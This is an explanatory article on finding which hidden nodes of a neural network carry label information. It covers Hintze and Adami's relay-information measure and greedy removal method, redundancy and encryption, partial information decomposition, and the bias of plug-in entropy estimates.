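# Locating information in a neural network by removing nodes in order of information loss

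## What it means to say where information resides in a network

A neural network is a computer model built from many small units, or nodes, that pass numbers to one another. Input nodes take in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and output nodes give the answer, such as which numeral the picture shows. Between them are hidden nodes, and nobody decides in advance what each one will do. A training procedure or, in some networks, a simulated evolution adjusts the connections until the answers are right. People can therefore have a working network without knowing which hidden nodes carry the information the output needs from the input, and locating information in the network means identifying those nodes.

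A neuroscientist can locate a function in a patch of brain tissue, but the nodes in an artificial layer have no such spatial arrangement. Hintze and Adami (2023) point out in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* that reordering a layer's nodes, along with their connections, doesn't change the computation. A location can therefore only be a list of nodes, and determining which nodes belong on it takes a little information theory.

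### The classifier as a channel

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, treats communication as the passage of a message through a channel that may lose some of it. A classifier, meaning a network that sorts its inputs into classes, fits this picture. Hintze and Adami work with MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten numerals. Somebody wrote a 7, and that label is the message. The picture brings it to the input nodes, the hidden layer passes it on, and the output nodes deliver a guess:

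label X → hidden states Y → output X_out

The message is only the image's label, one of ten digits. Hidden nodes may well encode how thick the pen was, but this counts as information only if it helps distinguish one digit from another.

To say how much of the message gets through, one needs a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has two values with probability ½, which gives exactly 1 bit. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest reading a bit as one yes/no question: ask "heads?" and the uncertainty has gone. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Ten equally likely numerals have log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

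Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears, on average, when one learns another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X when Y is known, and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) illustrates shared information with the two sides of a coin. Each side has 1 bit of entropy, but the pair also has only 1 bit because either side determines the other, so they share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two independent coins have 2 bits together and share none. Most real cases fall in between. For example, two fair coins that match four times in five share about 0.3 bit. *What is Information?* (Adami, 2016) describes information without formulas as whatever lets its holder predict more accurately than chance.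 The amount of shared information does not specify how the variables are related, and Timme and Lapish note that one cannot tell from a value of 0.05 bits between two neurons whether one excites or inhibits the other.

A third variable can change how much two others share. Conditional mutual information,

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z),

is what X and Y share for somebody who already knows Z. Imagine three coins that always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit, but given the third they share nothing, because the third has already told the whole story. Now imagine two independent fair coins and a third that shows heads exactly when the first two differ. The first two share nothing. Given the third, though, each of them settles the other, and they share 1 bit. (This rule for the third coin is "exclusive or", or XOR: with bits, the result is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.)

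*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls the difference I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z) interaction information, one of its several names. It is +1 bit for the three coins that land alike and −1 bit for the XOR coins. The value is negative when knowing the third variable makes the first two more informative about each other.

Before training, the classifier's weights are random and its guesses are roughly random too, so the label and the output share almost no information. If the classifier identifies every numeral correctly, they share the full 3.32 bits. The label can affect the output only through the hidden layer, so the data processing inequality applies. In the notation of *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023), I(A;B) ≥ I(A;C) for any chain A → B → C in which A and C are independent given B. The hidden layer as a whole must therefore share at least as much information with the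 label as the output does. However, because the inequality applies to the whole layer, it does not help in choosing among the nodes inside it.

### Two kinds of network

In a feed-forward network, numbers move in one direction, from input to output. The one that Hintze and Adami trained on MNIST has 784 input nodes, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, then a single hidden layer of 20 nodes, then 10 output nodes, one per numeral. Each hidden node multiplies every pixel value by a separate weight, adds up the products and applies the function tanh, which turns the sum into an activation between −1 and 1. The output nodes do the same with the 20 hidden activations, and the network's answer is the numeral whose output node has the highest activation. No activations carry over from one image to the next, so the state of the hidden layer depends only on the current image.

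*Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes a Markov Brain (the capital B marks it as artificial) as a list of input, output and hidden node states together with a set of logic gates. It has no layers. At each update, all the gates simultaneously read the states of a few nodes, look up the result in their tables and write it to a few nodes. The states are binary in the versions discussed here. A long string of numbers, the genome, specifies which nodes each gate reads, which it writes to and what its table contains. Random mutation and selection for performance shape the Brain over thousands of generations. Because one gate can write to a hidden node that another gate reads at the next update, a Brain has memory, and a hidden node may hold a bit that arrived several updates ago. The channel then runs through time, and some fact about the world, such as the direction in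 which an object is moving, takes the place of the label.

### Correlation, dependence and sufficiency

Asking where information resides in a network can mean asking which nodes correlate with the label, which nodes would change the output if they were changed, or which smallest set of nodes is enough to determine the label. An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to all three.

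Suppose one hidden node carries the label and feeds the output, while a second node copies the first but connects to nothing further. Both nodes correlate with the label, but the output depends only on the first. Either node alone is enough to recover the label, so there are two smallest sets of nodes that carry it, one of which has no effect on the output.

The gap between correlation and dependence is a known problem in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work internally. Researchers commonly use probes, small separate models trained to read a variable from the hidden activations. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a powerful enough probe measures mutual information, but probes can also succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both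 directions in vision transformers, a type of image network, that counted objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the predictions. In a middle layer, the same kind of replacement flipped the predictions, although probes recovered little about the count.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Probes decoded many task variables, but erasing the directions the probes relied on had about the same effect as erasing random ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a finding about biological brains. Grootswagers and colleagues could decode the category of what a person was looking at from broad parts of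 the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how the person would categorise it.

Bohm and colleagues define sufficiency exactly through the distinct informative set, a set of nodes that predicts the variable of interest to a chosen degree (perfectly, in the strictest case) and contains no smaller set that does. One variable can have several such sets. Some may predict it only because their nodes mirror the ones the network uses, which Bohm and colleagues call coincidental prediction. An outside observer can therefore read the information from a distinct informative set without any unneeded nodes, but the network's own output may not depend on that set.

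### Removing a node on paper and in the network

Running a trained network on all its images gives a table with one row per image, which records the label, the state of every hidden node and the output. For Hintze and Adami, removal is an operation on this table. They divide the hidden nodes into a relay set, Y_R, which contains the candidates for carrying the information, and a remainder, Y_0, which contains all the others. Removing a node means moving its column from Y_R to Y_0, without changing the table's entries or the network.

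Ablation disables nodes while the network runs. The experimenter either fixes a node's activation at some value (a knockout) or replaces or disturbs it with random values (noising), then checks whether the network's answers change. This gives direct evidence of whether the answers depend on that node. Removal alone cannot provide such evidence, because it only reanalyzes existing observations.

Ablation has to replace a node's activation with some value, and no value is neutral. Hintze and Adami imagine a node whose activation is 1.0 whatever the picture. Fixing it at 1.0 changes nothing, so the node looks useless. Fixing it at −1.0 may make the network's answers much worse, even though a node that never varies carries no information about any picture. Markov Brains have the same problem. Deleting a node would leave gates connected to nothing, so the experimenter has to set it to 0, 1, or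 a random number, and the loss of function depends on that choice, according to Hintze and colleagues. Removing nodes in order of information loss doesn't require choosing a replacement value.

### Three networks with two nodes

Ranking hidden nodes by their individual mutual information with the label fails to locate the label, even with only two nodes. Let X be a single fair bit that a network must pass to its output, and consider three ways of doing so.

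- (a) Node 1 holds X. Node 2 is idle and stays at 0.
- (b) Both nodes hold copies of X.
- (c) Node 1 holds a random key N, a fair bit that has nothing to do with X. Node 2 holds X XOR N. The output combines the two nodes with another XOR, which cancels the key and gives back X.

The table shows, in bits, the unconditional information of each node and each pair of nodes, which is the mutual information between the label and the states of those nodes taken alone.

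| Network | Node 1: I(X;Y_1) | Node 2: I(X;Y_2) | Both: I(X;Y_1,Y_2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One holder, one idle node | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (b) Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c) Key and encrypted bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking the nodes works in network (a). In network (b), the single-node values add up to 2 bits, although the label has only 1 bit of information. That information is redundant because more than one node holds it, so removing one of those nodes loses no information from the network as a whole.

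In (c) the single-node values add up to zero. Node 2 equals N when X is 0 and the opposite of N when X is 1. Either way it is 1 half the time, so it gives no information about X on its own. Node 1 is unrelated to X. Yet the two nodes match exactly when X is 0, so anyone who sees both knows the bit. Information that several nodes hold jointly and none holds alone is called encrypted information. Many authors call it "synergistic", but "encrypted" is literally accurate, since this is the one-time pad, or Vernam cipher, with N as its key. Bohm and colleagues found encrypted information in Brains that had evolved to do a simple memory task.

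Their paper also gives the identity behind the table:

I(X;Y_1,Y_2) = I(X;Y_1) + I(X;Y_2) − I(X;Y_1;Y_2).

The last term is the interaction information from the coin examples. It is 0 in network (a), +1 in (b) and −1 in (c). The single-node values can be misleading even when this term is 0. If two groups of nodes hold copies of one bit and an encrypted version of a second, the +1 and the −1 cancel, so the values add up to the right total by coincidence.

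Partial encryption is more common among logic gates than perfect encryption. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested all 16 gates with two inputs and one output, using fair random bits as inputs. XOR and its negation hide each input's contribution completely. In the other gates that depend on both inputs, such as AND and OR, the interaction information is −0.19 bits. Each input alone is informative about the output, but the two amounts add up to 0.62 bits, while the output has 0.81 bits of entropy. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami call this obfuscation.

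Network (b) can also show how removal and ablation differ. Suppose the output is either the OR or the AND of the two copies. In normal running, both versions always output X and their recorded tables are identical, so no calculation on the tables could distinguish them. If we ablate node 1 by fixing it at 0, the OR version still outputs X, while the AND version outputs 0 whatever the label.

### Where the greedy method came from

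If scores for single nodes are misleading, one has to score sets of nodes, and each added node doubles the number of sets. Bohm and colleagues could score every set of a Brain's eight memory nodes because there are only 255, but the 20 hidden nodes of the MNIST network form more than a million. In February 2023, Arend Hintze of Dalarna University in Sweden and Christoph Adami of Michigan State University, a co-author of the earlier work, published a shortcut. They wanted to find functional modules, which are groups of nodes that each do a particular job, partly in the hope of understanding why networks that learn a new task often lose the ability to do an old one.

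The search begins with all hidden nodes in the relay set. It tries removing each node in turn, permanently removes the one whose removal loses the least relay information, and repeats this until no nodes are left. Relay information is the information shared by the label, the output and the relay set, given the states of the hidden nodes outside the set. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time and never revises an earlier one. For 20 nodes, it takes 210 evaluations.

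The method is meant to find the most informative set of nodes of each size and to rank the nodes by importance. Hintze and Adami claim that it does so in most cases, but that errors in the entropies and redundancy among nodes can interfere. Errors arise because one has to estimate the entropies from a limited number of images. Redundancy is a problem in network (b), whose two nodes are exact copies. Removing either one changes the score by the same amount, so their order in the ranking is arbitrary.

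## Defining relay information, the quantity to track

To rank nodes by how much information their removal loses, we need to measure the information a set of nodes holds. Unconditional information compares the nodes with the label alone, so it also counts information that never reaches the output. Hintze and Adami wanted a measure that involves both the label and the output, so they began with the information that the label, the hidden nodes and the output all share.

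### From three-way information to relay information

Interaction information, which came to +1 bit for the three coins that always land alike, is a measure of this kind. For the label X, the output X_out and the hidden layer Y, it is

I(X;X_out;Y) = I(X;X_out) − I(X;X_out|Y).

This is the part of the information between label and output that the hidden layer accounts for. Writing out both terms on the right as entropies gives the form that Hintze and Adami use:

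I(X;X_out;Y) = H(X) + H(X_out) + H(Y) − H(X,X_out) − H(X,Y) − H(X_out,Y) + H(X,X_out,Y).

In a feed-forward network with one hidden layer, the second term is zero. The output nodes receive only the hidden activations, so those activations determine the output, and knowing the label as well would add no information about it. The three-way information therefore equals I(X;X_out), or 3.32 bits for a perfect classifier.

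That result is about the layer as a whole. To get at the nodes inside it, Hintze and Adami split the layer into the relay set Y_R and the remainder Y_0. In the split they are looking for, the remainder plays no part in the transmission, so that I(X;X_out;Y_0) = 0. A node might belong there because its connections to the inputs or the outputs have zero weight. Relay information is then the three-way information of the relay set, given the states of the remainder:

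I_R = I(X;X_out;Y_R|Y_0) = I(X;X_out|Y_0) − I(X;X_out|Y_R,Y_0).

(In the paper the label is X_in, and an H stands where this formula has an I. The quantity is the same.)

Hintze and Adami condition on the remainder, Y_0, to exclude the contribution of idle nodes that copy a relay, though they say they could have used the plain three-way information I(X;X_out;Y_R). Such a node neither reads from the input nor writes to the output, but its state follows that of a node that does both. Because removing it loses no information, it may end up in the remainder, which then shares information with the label and the output. Hintze and Adami thought idle copies were unlikely in their own small network and more common in recurrent networks, networks with several layers and natural brains.

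### What the formula reduces to

The relay set and the remainder together make up the whole hidden layer. If the hidden layer fixes the output, the last term of the definition is zero for the same reason as before, which leaves

I_R = I(X;X_out|Y_0).

The states of the relay set have dropped out of the formula. One can calculate the relay information of a set of nodes without looking at those nodes, only at the ones outside it. (In practice Hintze and Adami round each activation to 0 or 1, and the rounded states may not fix the output exactly, so a small second term can survive.)

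For a perfect classifier the formula gets simpler still. The output then equals the label, and what the two share given Y_0 is just the uncertainty about the label that Y_0 leaves open:

I_R = H(X|Y_0) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y_0).

Relay information is the information of all the nodes minus the information of the remainder. Suppose the remainder reveals only whether the numeral is odd or even, which is 1 bit. The relay set then scores 3.32 − 1 = 2.32 bits. The score is the same whether the set's nodes hold the complete label or only what the remainder lacks.

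With an imperfect classifier, relay information can increase when a node is removed from the relay set. For example, suppose a network has to pass on a single fair bit. One hidden node holds the bit, and another switches on when the pen stroke is thick, which happens in one picture out of ten regardless of the bit. The output is the XOR of the two, so every thick stroke flips the answer. The network is right 90% of the time, and label and output share 0.53 bits. If the stroke node is moved to the remainder, knowing the stroke's thickness makes it possible to undo the flip. Label and output then share 1 bit given Y_0, so relay information rises from 0.53 bits to 1 bit.

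Hintze and Adami build their search on the principle that a smaller set cannot have more information than a larger set that contains it. This always holds for unconditional information, and it holds for relay information when the classifier is perfect. If the classifier is imperfect, relay information can rise when a node is removed, but never by more than H(X|X_out), the uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the output. For a ten-numeral network with 96% accuracy, about what theirs reached, that uncertainty is at most 0.37 bits, so any rise should be small in their case.

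### Relay information about one numeral

A single score for all ten numerals can't reveal which nodes deal with the 7s. For that, Hintze and Adami replace the label with ten yes/no variables, Z_1 to Z_10, one for each numeral: is this picture a 7 or not? They break up the network's answer in the same way, into X_out^(1) to X_out^(10). The particular relay information about numeral i is

I_R(i) = I(Z_i;X_out^(i);Y_R|Y_0).

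The split into relay set and remainder can differ from one numeral to the next, so one can ask whether the network has a separate module for each numeral.

Each of these values has a lower maximum than the total. If all numerals are equally common, the answer to "is it a 7?" is yes one time in ten, so its entropy is 0.47 bits, and even a perfect classifier can't relay more than that about any one numeral. The ten values also don't add up to the information about the label, because the ten questions overlap. Knowing that a picture is a 7 also answers the other nine. For a perfect classifier, the values sum to 4.7 bits, while the information about the label is only 3.32 bits.

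For the same reason, even a perfectly specialised node carries some information about other numerals. For example, a node that is on for 7s and off for everything else has about 0.02 bits of information about the 1s, because the picture is certainly not a 1 when the node is on, and is slightly more likely than before to be a 1 when it is off. Real nodes may overlap by more, since some numerals look alike, and Hintze and Adami mention 1 and 7 as a pair that could produce such a correlation. A small amount of information about a second numeral is therefore not evidence that a node also specialises in that numeral.

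### The copies and the encrypted pair

The two-node networks show how relay information behaves when information is redundant or encrypted. Each network transmits one fair bit perfectly, so I_R = 1 − I(X;Y_0).

In the example with two copies of the label, I_R is 1 bit when both nodes are in the relay set, because the remainder is empty. Removing node 1 puts a copy of the label into the remainder. The remainder then determines the label, so I_R falls to 0, and removing node 2 loses nothing further. In the example with the key and the encrypted bit, I_R also starts at 1 bit. Removing either node puts one random-looking bit into the remainder. That bit alone carries no information about the label, so I_R stays at 1 bit and falls to 0 only when the second node is removed.

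Unconditional information gives the opposite result in both cases. One copy holds the same information as two, so all of it remains until both copies are removed. With the encrypted pair, the first removal leaves a node that holds no information on its own.

| Network | Relay information: first loss | Relay information: second loss | Unconditional information: first loss | Unconditional information: second loss |
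|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Key and encrypted bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(If one node holds the label and the other is idle, the two measures agree. Removing the idle node loses 0 and removing the other loses 1.)

This happens because the two measures compare a node with different sets of nodes. For a perfect classifier, removing node n lowers relay information by I(X;Y_n|Y_0), the information the node adds to the nodes already removed. The same removal lowers unconditional information by what the node adds to the nodes that stay. Removing a node that has an exact copy therefore leaves unconditional information unchanged if the copy stays, and leaves relay information unchanged if the copy has already been removed.

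The text of the 2023 paper fits unconditional information better than it fits the paper's own equation. Hintze and Adami describe a network in which three nodes form a relay and two more duplicate its information, and they write that removing any one of the five will not reduce the information. Under their equation, removing a node does reduce it, unless that node is uninformative on its own. They also write that removing any node from an encrypted set can leave the others with a relay information of zero, but under their equation a key and an encrypted bit still have the full bit after one of them is removed. In the appendix, where they prove that the search works when nothing is redundant, the loss for node 1 out of three is I(X_out;Y_1|Y_2,Y_3), which is the information the node adds to the remaining nodes, with the output in place of the label.

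When the pseudocode scores a trial removal, it conditions on the remainder from before the trial, so the node being tested is in neither the remainder nor the set of nodes that stay. At the first step the remainder is empty, so for a perfect classifier the score is exactly the unconditional information of the nodes that stay. A missing prime mark in the printed formula could explain this discrepancy.

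Hintzelab has published the program on GitHub as *Entropy Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*. The repository describes an "information relay decomposition using a greedy algorithm", which could refer to either measure. Anyone reusing the published results would need to check the source files for how the score treats nodes already removed from the set. The program tracks unconditional information if the score ignores those nodes, and relay information if it conditions on them, in which case the paper's remarks about redundant and encrypted nodes don't apply to the program's output.

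Idle copies were the reason for conditioning, but they can also make it give a misleading result. Suppose node 1 carries the label to the output and node 2 is an idle copy of node 1. If node 2 is in the remainder, Y_0 already determines the label, so the relay information of node 1 is zero, even though the output depends on it. Without conditioning, it would be 1 bit. Conditioning guarantees that information available in the remainder doesn't count towards the relay set, but it can't distinguish an original from its copy.

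### Which measure suits which question

Relay information is still a reasonable measure. Hintze and Adami describe it in their discussion as the information that passes through a set of nodes and not through other nodes in the same channel. For a perfect classifier, the equation matches that description because it gives the amount of information that the rest of the layer could not supply.

Relay information helps predict the damage from knocking out nodes. Suppose someone knocks out the entire relay set of a perfect classifier with one hidden layer by fixing each of its nodes at a constant. Before the knockout, the output shared all of H(X) with the label. Now it depends only on the remaining nodes, so by the data processing inequality it shares at most I(X;Y_0). The knockout therefore destroys at least I_R bits, provided I_R was computed from the exact activations and not from rounded ones.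 With the encrypted pair, knocking out either node destroys the whole bit. With the two copies, the guaranteed damage from knocking out one node is zero, and the actual damage depends on whether the output takes the OR or the AND of the copies.

Unconditional information is the right choice for finding a small set of nodes from which one can read the label. Suppose we add a third node to the encrypted pair, one that matches the label four times out of five and so holds about 0.28 bits. The pair determines the label completely, so a search that tracks unconditional information removes the third node first, at no loss, and keeps the pair. A search that tracks relay information removes the key or the encrypted bit first, because removing either one appears to lose no information, and then removes the third node. It keeps only one half of the pair, which by itself contains no information about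 the label.

The weakness appears at the first step, when the remainder is empty. The relay information lost by removing a node is then the node's own unconditional information, so the first removal repeats the single-node ranking that fails on encrypted information. Redundancy instead causes trouble for unconditional information, because removing a node that has a duplicate loses no information, however much the node holds.

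### Separating redundancy from synergy

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, tries to give redundant and encrypted information a number each, so that nobody has to choose a measure that favours one of them. For two nodes it divides the information about the label into four parts: R, the redundant information that both nodes hold; U_1 and U_2, the unique information that only one of them holds; and S, the synergistic (or encrypted) information. The parts have to satisfy

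I(X;Y_1) = R + U_1,

I(X;Y_2) = R + U_2,

I(X;Y_1,Y_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.

If no part can be negative, these equations determine every part in each of the small networks. The network with one holder and an idle node has U_1 = 1, the copies have R = 1, and the encrypted pair has S = 1. In each case, all other parts are zero.

The decomposition also explains why unconditional and relay information differ. The unconditional information of node 1 is R + U_1, the redundant part plus the part unique to the node. Its relay information, for a perfect classifier with node 2 as the remainder, is U_1 + S, the unique part plus the synergistic part.

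The two measures together don't determine R and S. Suppose the label consists of two independent fair bits, A and B, and compare two networks. In the first, one group of nodes holds A and another holds B. In the second, both groups hold A, and together they hold B in encrypted form. In both networks, each group has 1 bit of unconditional information and 1 bit of relay information. But the first network has no redundancy or encryption, while the second has one bit of each.

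The three equations have four unknowns, so they don't determine the parts. The gap grows quickly with more nodes. Three nodes give 7 equations for 18 parts, and five give 31 equations for 7,579. We therefore need a separate definition of redundancy. For each possible value of the label, Williams and Beer calculated how much each node contributes about that value (its "specific information") and kept the smaller amount, then averaged over the values. In both networks with A and B, each group contributes 1 bit about every value, so their definition gives R = 1 for both. It compares how much information the groups hold and ignores whether they hold the same information.

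Bohm and colleagues reject the approach for a different reason, which they take from a 1999 paper by Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister. They object that specific information is defined so that it is never negative, and that it loses additivity as a result. Additivity means that information about a two-part fact equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part given the first. Ordinary mutual information is additive, and one would hesitate to call a quantity information if it weren't. Bohm and colleagues prefer to keep interaction information, including its negative values, which they read as a sign of encryption.

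A better definition of redundancy could meet the objection only by giving up another property. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that three properties are incompatible: no part is negative, the parts obey a chain rule (in effect, additivity for two-part labels), and the amounts stay the same when the values are renamed, for example by writing 0, 1, 2, 3 as 00, 01, 10, 11. Mutual information has all three properties. A decomposition that restores the chain rule must therefore either allow negative parts or give amounts that depend on how the values are named. So the fault that Bohm and colleagues found in one definition is partly a fault of partial information decomposition in general.

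The obvious fix for the example with A and B, requiring that two nodes holding independent bits have zero redundancy about the pair, has a similar problem. Matthias and colleagues tighten an earlier proof by Rauh and colleagues that, with three or more nodes, this requirement conflicts with non-negative parts if renaming values must make no difference.

*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) disputes the rule that the parts must add up to the whole. Any two of the XOR coins determine the third, but only jointly, so there is 1 bit of synergy about each coin. That makes 3 bits in total, but the coins' joint entropy is only 2 bits. The paper concludes that the rule is incompatible with synergy. This seems less worrying for locating a label, because the 3 bits come from treating each coin as the target in turn, whereas a classifier has one target and its equations balance.

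Researchers still use the decomposition. Göttingen University's *Looking deep into the Network* (2023) reports that a team there applied it to the successive layers of a network that reads handwritten numbers. The information was spread over fewer nodes in layers closer to the output, and training also reduced the number of nodes involved. This finding shows how widely information is spread within each layer but doesn't identify which nodes hold it.

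## Estimating information from recorded activations

Relay information and unconditional information are both calculated from probabilities that are unknown for a trained network. The usual method is to count how often each combination of label, hidden states and output occurs in the table of recorded runs, and use these frequencies as the probabilities. The result is called the plug-in estimate.

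Counting states only works if they recur, but the activation of a tanh node can be any number between −1 and 1. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) discusses the same problem in recordings from nerve cells. A finite sample of continuous responses will almost certainly contain no two that are identical, so each response identifies its stimulus. On MNIST, any hidden node whose activation varied from image to image would seem to hold the full 3.32 bits about the label, even if it was useless.

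### Turning activations into countable states

Hintze and Adami round each activation to 0 or 1, so each image produces a pattern of 20 bits in the hidden layer. The earlier work with Bohm used each node's median activation as the threshold, which puts half of the images on each side and forces every node to have exactly 1 bit of entropy. Hintze and Adami found this inappropriate for most nodes and switched to k-means clustering with two clusters. This method assigns each activation to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.

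The choice of threshold can matter a lot. If a node's activation is near 0.9 for every 7 and near −0.9 for every other image, k-means puts the threshold around 0, and the resulting bit holds all 0.47 bits of information about whether the image is a 7. The median lies among the activations for the other images, so a median split groups the 7s with almost half of those images, and the resulting bit holds only 0.11 bits of that information.

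Neither method accounts for how much a node's activation varies. Both assign one bit to a node that varies between 0.90 and 0.91, the same as to one that varies between −1 and 1, although the output may hardly respond to the smaller change.

Finer bins lose less information but create more possible activation patterns. With three bins per node, 20 nodes have about 3.5 billion patterns. Panzeri and Treves suggest increasing the number of bins until the estimate, after correction for sample size, stops changing much. With small samples, they accept a compromise between information lost to coarse bins and errors from too few samples per bin.

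### What rounding breaks

Rounded activations may not determine the output. Activations of 0.2 and 0.9 both count as 1, so two images can produce the same 20 bits but different outputs.

Suppose a network sends one of four equally likely labels through a single node, with activations of −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The output always matches the label, so the two share 2 bits. After rounding, the recorded node has only 1 bit. The hidden layer then seems to hold less information than the output that depends on it, which the data processing inequality rules out for the exact activations. When the node is in the relay set and the remainder is empty, the short formula for relay information, I(X;X_out|Y_0), gives 2 bits. The full definition subtracts I(X;X_out|Y_R,Y_0), which is 1 bit after rounding, leaving 1 bit.

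Anyone working with rounded states should therefore calculate both terms. The second term, calculated over the whole hidden layer, measures how much of the shared information the rounded states do not account for. A small value can be trusted only if most patterns occur many times. If every image had its own pattern, each pattern would have only one recorded output, and the estimate would be zero.

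### Twenty nodes and 60,000 images

Plug-in estimates of entropy are too low on average. If somebody tosses a fair coin twice, the two results agree half the time, giving an estimated entropy of 0, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, but the coin has 1 bit. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the plug-in estimate never errs upwards on average and derives the leading term of the error. In bits, it is

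bias ≈ −(M − 1)/(2N ln 2),

where N is the number of samples and M is the number of states that can occur.

Hintze and Adami's rule of thumb is that this formula, without the minus sign, should give a result far below 1. For 20 binary nodes, which have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns, and 60,000 training images, it gives 12.6 bits.

The real error can't be that large. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of log₂(1 + (M − 1)/N), which is 4.2 bits here and still more than the total information in the label. The larger estimate uses only the first term of a series in powers of 1/N, and Panzeri and Treves warn that the later terms become very large when the data are too scarce.

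Adding the first term back doesn't solve the problem in general. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), Liam Paninski showed that, with or without this correction, the worst-case error doesn't vanish when the sample is only a fixed multiple of the number of states. The plug-in estimate needs many more samples than states.

### Are there really only ten states?

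Hintze and Adami reply that a trained network uses very few of the possible patterns. They measured the entropy of the hidden layer over the training images and got about 3.319 bits, far below the 15.87 bits they would expect if the images were spread evenly over the patterns. This entropy corresponds to 2^3.319 = 9.98 "effective" states, and with M = 9.98 the bias formula gives a bias of about 0.0001 bits.

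They also looked at the activations before rounding. K-means clustering worked best with about ten clusters, judging by when adding more stopped bringing the activations much closer to their cluster centres. A principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, also showed that the images grouped by numeral.

This answers the 12.6 bits well, but it uses the wrong value for M in the formula. M is the number of patterns that can occur, including rare ones, and entropy gives little information about that number. Suppose ten patterns account for 99% of images in equal shares, and 1,990 rare patterns share the remaining 1%. The entropy is 3.48 bits, or about 11 effective states, but M is 2,000, so the formula gives a bias of 0.024 bits. That is more than 200 times the bias for ten states, though still small compared with 3.32 bits.

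Clustering doesn't determine the number of patterns either. If a cluster of activations straddles the thresholds of eight nodes, rounding can split it into as many as 256 patterns, so ten such clusters could produce 2,560.

The measured entropy, 3.319 bits, is also surprisingly low. The MNIST training labels have an entropy of 3.320 bits, a little below log₂ 10 because some numerals are more common than others. If the hidden patterns identify the numeral, they can therefore hardly vary among images of the same numeral. Yet if each of the 20 nodes independently took its less usual value for 1% of the images of each numeral, the entropy would rise by 1.6 bits. So either nearly all images of the same numeral produce the same 20-bit pattern, or 3.319 bits is the entropy of something other than the rounded patterns. Hintze and Adami don't report how many distinct patterns occurred, but anyone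 can count them by running Hintzelab's published code.

### How bias can change the order of removal

Mutual information errs in the opposite direction from entropy. Its formula subtracts the joint entropy H(X,Y), which usually has the largest downward error because it has the most states, and this pushes the estimate up. Panzeri and Treves give the leading term, which for ten numerals is

bias ≈ (Σ M_x − M − 9)/(2N ln 2).

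Here M_x is the number of patterns that numeral x can produce, and the sum runs over all ten numerals. The bias therefore depends on how many patterns the numerals share. With 2,000 patterns and 60,000 images, it is practically zero if no two numerals share a pattern and 0.22 bits if every numeral can produce every pattern.

The bias differs between sets of nodes, so it can change which node the greedy search removes. Suppose removing node A truly loses 0.03 bits of unconditional information and removing node B loses 0.04 bits, so A should go first. But node A often varies between images that agree on all the other nodes, so removing it merges many patterns. Suppose Σ M_x − M is 1,000 for the set without A and 3,000 for the set without B. The bias then adds 0.012 bits to the estimate for the first set and 0.036 bits to the estimate for the second. The set without B now appears to retain 0.014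 bits more than the set without A, so the search removes B.

Because of this error, the method tends to keep nodes that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. The error matters most when the true losses are small, as expected in a network that spreads its information over many nodes.

With a perfect classifier, relay information is H(X) − I(X;Y_0), where Y_0 is the remainder, so overestimating I(X;Y_0) makes relay information too low. The error grows as the search moves more nodes into the remainder. La Torre and colleagues show the same effect in a small program that classifies triangles by their sides. They used 500 samples to estimate the information between one side and the program's answer, given the other two sides. The plug-in estimate was 0.004, while another estimator gave 0.127 from the same data.

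Scarce data can also make information look encrypted. In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found that limited sampling inflates synergy much more than redundancy. In one of their simulations, two neurons each respond with one of four spike counts at random, regardless of which of two stimuli is present. With 100 samples, the leading bias term is about 0.02 bits for each neuron alone but 0.11 bits for the pair. The pair therefore appears to hold about 0.065 bits more than the sum of the two neurons measured separately, although neither neuron carries any information about the stimulus.

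### Checking an estimate

The easiest check is to count the distinct patterns and the images whose pattern occurs only once. The share of such images estimates the chance that the next image will produce a pattern not yet in the table. If the share is well under 1%, the table already contains the patterns that nearly all new images would produce. Plug-in estimates for the whole layer are unreliable if the share is 30%.

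Shuffling the labels shows how large an information estimate can be by chance alone. Once the labels are randomly reassigned to images, the true information between label and hidden states is zero, so any nonzero estimate is error. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* describes this check for brain cells that respond to a mouse's position. The procedure averages the estimates from 500 shuffles per cell and subtracts that average from the original estimate.

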